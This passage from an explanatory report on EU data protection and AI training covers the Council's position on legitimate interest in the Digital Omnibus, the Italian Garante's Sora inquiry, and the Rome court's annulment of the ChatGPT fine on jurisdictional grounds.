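In April, national governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, opposed the article in a compromise text, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported this as final. iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* reported that the Council presidency deleted the article from its text of 10 June after ambassadors failed to agree. On 21 October 2026, the governments agreed on a negotiating position that restored legitimate interest for AI.

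The text is not yet law. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council and Commission, and any line could still change. The Council also wants to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the GDPR would still cover the newspaper story about Rossi.

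Opinions on the change are divided. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, counts it as a gain because it would remove legal uncertainty that has held back European AI. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, sees the Council's position as weakening data protection, and noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation". Schrems told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes*, 2026) that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies.

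The amendment would do only part of what Scorza called for. It would confirm the legal basis he already considered the least bad, but his concern was making opt-outs and other rights work. An unconditional right to object would help, because Rossi would not have to give reasons and the developer could not refuse by citing compelling grounds of its own. That right would still leave unclear what the developer must do with a model it has already trained. To close the gap Scorza described, legislators would probably have to specify when filtering is enough and when a company must make the model unlearn the data or retrain it, and set a deadline for doing so.

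## The Sora inquiry and the limits of enforcement

On 8 March 2024 the Garante announced an inquiry into Sora, an OpenAI model that turns a short written description into a video of up to a minute. OpenAI had shown sample clips three weeks earlier but had not released the model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Video-Making Service Faces EU Data Privacy Scrutiny* (2024) reported that the Garante gave the company 20 days to answer its questions because of Sora's possible effects on the personal data of people in the EU.

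The Sora inquiry was a request for information. The Garante made no specific accusation against OpenAI, as Pollina noted for Reuters. It had sent OpenAI formal charges in the separate ChatGPT case six weeks earlier.

### What the Garante wanted to know

Each of the Garante's questions bears on a different legal point:

- Was Sora available in the EU, or would it be? IAPP's *Garante asks OpenAI for clarity around Sora product* (2024) puts this question first. The GDPR applies to a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people inside it, so the answer would help decide whether the law covered Sora at all.
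- How did OpenAI train the model? The answer could show whether OpenAI might have managed with less personal data, which matters for the necessity part of the legitimate interest test.
- Which data did it collect, and from where? Someone who uploads a clip to OpenAI can read its terms first. Someone who appears in a scraped clip has had no dealings with the company.
- Did the material include personal data? If it didn't, the GDPR would not apply to the training.
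- Did it include special categories of data? OpenAI would then also need an Article 9 exception.
- How would OpenAI inform users and non-users? Non-users depend on this most, because they can't object to training they have never heard of.
- What was the legal basis? Once OpenAI had named one, the Garante could check whether it met the conditions.

### Faces, voices and passers-by

Suppose a tourist films the market in Parma and uploads the clip to a video site. Maria Rossi appears in it for four seconds, on crutches, arguing with a stallholder. She did not publish the clip and probably doesn't know it exists. Her face and voice are still personal data if someone could identify her from them, even though the clip doesn't name her.

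Her face becomes a special category of data only when somebody processes it by technical means to identify her, as Clearview AI did with its photographs. But her crutches reveal something about her health, and footage of a religious procession or a political rally can reveal the religious beliefs or political opinions of everyone in the crowd.

Rossi could find the newspaper story about her accident by searching for her name, but that search won't find the tourist's clip. For the same reason, putting her name on an opt-out list wouldn't keep the clip out of training. She could send OpenAI a photograph of herself, but the company would have to run facial recognition over its whole collection to look for her. That would mean processing the biometric data of everyone else in it, which might be more intrusive than the training. The video site could block crawlers, but even the tourist may have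 no say in whether it does.

Personal data are also harder to remove from video than from text. Changing the names in a news story barely affects what a language model learns from it. But if a developer blurs Rossi's face in the clip, a video model learns less about how to draw realistic faces, and her friends might still recognise her voice or her walk.

A video generator can also put a recognisable person into a scene that never happened. The risk is greater for politicians and actors, who appear in thousands of clips, than for a baker who appears in one. A model probably could not reproduce Rossi from four seconds of footage, but she would have no easy way to check.

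### No public outcome

No reply from OpenAI or decision by the Garante on Sora has come to light. In a summary of its work that July, the Garante (2024) said only that it had opened the inquiry. A list of English press releases on the Garante's website has no later entry on Sora, though it runs to February 2026. The list is a selection, and a regulator can close an inquiry without announcing it, so this one may have ended.

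OpenAI released Sora in December 2024 but didn't open it to EU users until the end of February 2025. The company may have wanted more time to deal with European rules, but there is no public evidence that the Garante's questions caused the delay.

No comment by Scorza on Sora has come to light either, and the questions were the Garante's, not his own.

### Why Ireland has the lead

There is a legal reason why the Garante might have had difficulty deciding the Sora case, whatever OpenAI answered.

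Each national authority normally enforces the GDPR in its own country. But if a company has an establishment in the EU and its processing affects people in several member states, the authority in the country of its main or only establishment takes the lead. The other authorities can comment on or object to its draft decision, and the EDPB settles disputes they can't resolve. This "one-stop shop" is meant to let the company deal with a single regulator and to give people across the EU the same protection.

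A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so any national authority can act against it. This allowed the Garante to suspend ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023. OpenAI had incorporated an Irish subsidiary a few days earlier, but the Irish authority formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment only on 15 February 2024, according to Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judgment on OpenAI's appeal.

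The Garante announced the Sora inquiry three weeks after that recognition. By then, decisions about an EU-wide service normally fell to Ireland's regulator. The Garante could still ask questions and share the answers with its Irish counterpart. It could also take temporary measures in an emergency or act on a case that affected people only in Italy, though a general-purpose video generator would hardly be such a case.

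The Garante might have argued that OpenAI had trained the first version of Sora before February, when the company still had no lead authority. OpenAI could have replied that it had not yet offered Sora to anyone in the EU, so the GDPR did not apply to that training. It could have drawn on a similar argument from the ChatGPT case. These obstacles may explain why no Sora decision followed, though no public source confirms this.

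### The ChatGPT decision

The ChatGPT case had started earlier and got much further. It began with a bug that, on 20 March 2023, showed some users the titles of other people's chats, and it soon grew to include the training data. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) lists Scorza among the four members at the meeting, with vice-president Ginevra Cerrina Feroni as rapporteur. The Garante (2024) announced on 20 December that OpenAI had to pay 15 million euros and run a six-month information campaign.

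The decision also records that OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of the data in the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, and that it had licensed or produced the rest. OpenAI said it excluded websites with large volumes of personal data but could not exclude all personal information in advance, because the model needed some to learn how language works and to understand users' questions.

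The Garante's charge on the legal basis rested on a narrow point, that a controller must choose its basis before it starts processing and be able to prove that it did. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after training the model on scraped data. The earliest draft of its risk assessment dated from 24 February 2023. Its assessment of legitimate interest was undated, and OpenAI produced it only after the Garante asked for more information.

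OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had started as a free research preview, and that the GDPR began to apply only when people in the EU started using it as a service. It said its lawyers had begun documenting the legal basis on 11 January 2023. According to the Tribunale di Roma's summary of the decision, the Garante held that OpenAI had not proved that it identified a legal basis for training before it began to process the data.

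This finding concerns timing and proof. It does not rule out legitimate interest as a basis for scraping, and the Garante had allowed OpenAI to choose that basis in April 2023. The Garante also found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the data breach, informed people poorly, launched without age checks and failed to carry out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023.

Because Ireland had taken the lead by then, the Garante ruled only on breaches it considered to have ended before 15 February 2024. It sent Ireland the files on those it considered ongoing. The inaccuracy of ChatGPT's answers may have been one of these, since it was among the Garante's original concerns but is not on the court's list of breaches.

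### Why the Rome court annulled the fine

OpenAI appealed to the Rome court, which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, two months after Scorza resigned, the court annulled the whole decision. It ruled on only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, which was that the Garante no longer had the power to decide.

The court accepted that the Garante had lawfully started the formal proceedings in January 2024. But the company acquired an EU establishment in February, and the GDPR does not explicitly cover such a change halfway through a case. The court therefore turned to a 2019 EDPB opinion, which is not binding but which it treated as an authoritative guide. Under that opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made its final decision. The Garante made its decision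 more than eight months after the Irish authority took the lead.

The Garante argued that the opinion covered only continuing breaches. The court concluded that it could cover finished breaches too because, according to the opinion, its questions concern "mainly" continuing ones. The court also found the Garante's distinction impractical, because a court would have to examine the breaches in detail before it knew whether the authority had the power to rule on them. It noted that other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

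The legal scholars Christakis and Monga (2026) find this unconvincing. In *Establish, Then Escape?* they argue that which authority can act should depend on whether the breach was already over. Ireland has the lead because OpenAI has an establishment there, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT before that establishment existed. They therefore doubt that the Irish authority could penalise the launch, and if it couldn't, no authority could. They give the example of DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment and faces investigations by a dozen European authorities. If DeepSeek set up an establishment and had it recognised a month before the first fine, all the pending national cases could collapse.

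In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm is less worried. It expects the Irish authority to take over the allegations, so that the file "merely changes hands". The EDPB opinion supports this, stating that transferred cases continue under the new lead authority. But an Italian court cannot make the Irish authority pursue the case, and there is no known Irish decision on ChatGPT's launch. Christakis and Monga's concern is hard to dismiss until there is one.

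The Garante said in March 2026 that it could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the court's reasons. The reasons became available on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe’s AI privacy rules are being gamed*. No appeal has been publicly reported since.

### What remains open on scraping

The court ruled only on which regulator may decide the case. It did not consider whether developers may scrape data, whether OpenAI had a valid legal basis, or whether the GDPR applied to training done before ChatGPT reached Europe. OpenAI therefore can't present the annulment as approval of its methods.

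The Garante has lost its most important finding against a developer. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the fine the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe over the public launch of generative AI. Even if the finding had survived, it would have established little about scraping beyond a developer's duty to choose and document its legal basis before it starts. It would not have answered Scorza's harder question of how people can make their rights effective once a developer relies on legitimate interest.

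Regulators have had more success pressing companies to change their practices. The Cross-Border Data Forum points out that OpenAI published a privacy notice and introduced an opt-out from training within weeks of the 2023 suspension. In August 2024 the Irish authority asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the following month.

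That protected X's users faster than a fine would have, but it left people without a ruling they could use against another developer on the legal basis for training. If Maria Rossi wanted to complain about OpenAI today, she could still write to the Garante in Italian, but the Garante would normally have to pass her complaint to Dublin.
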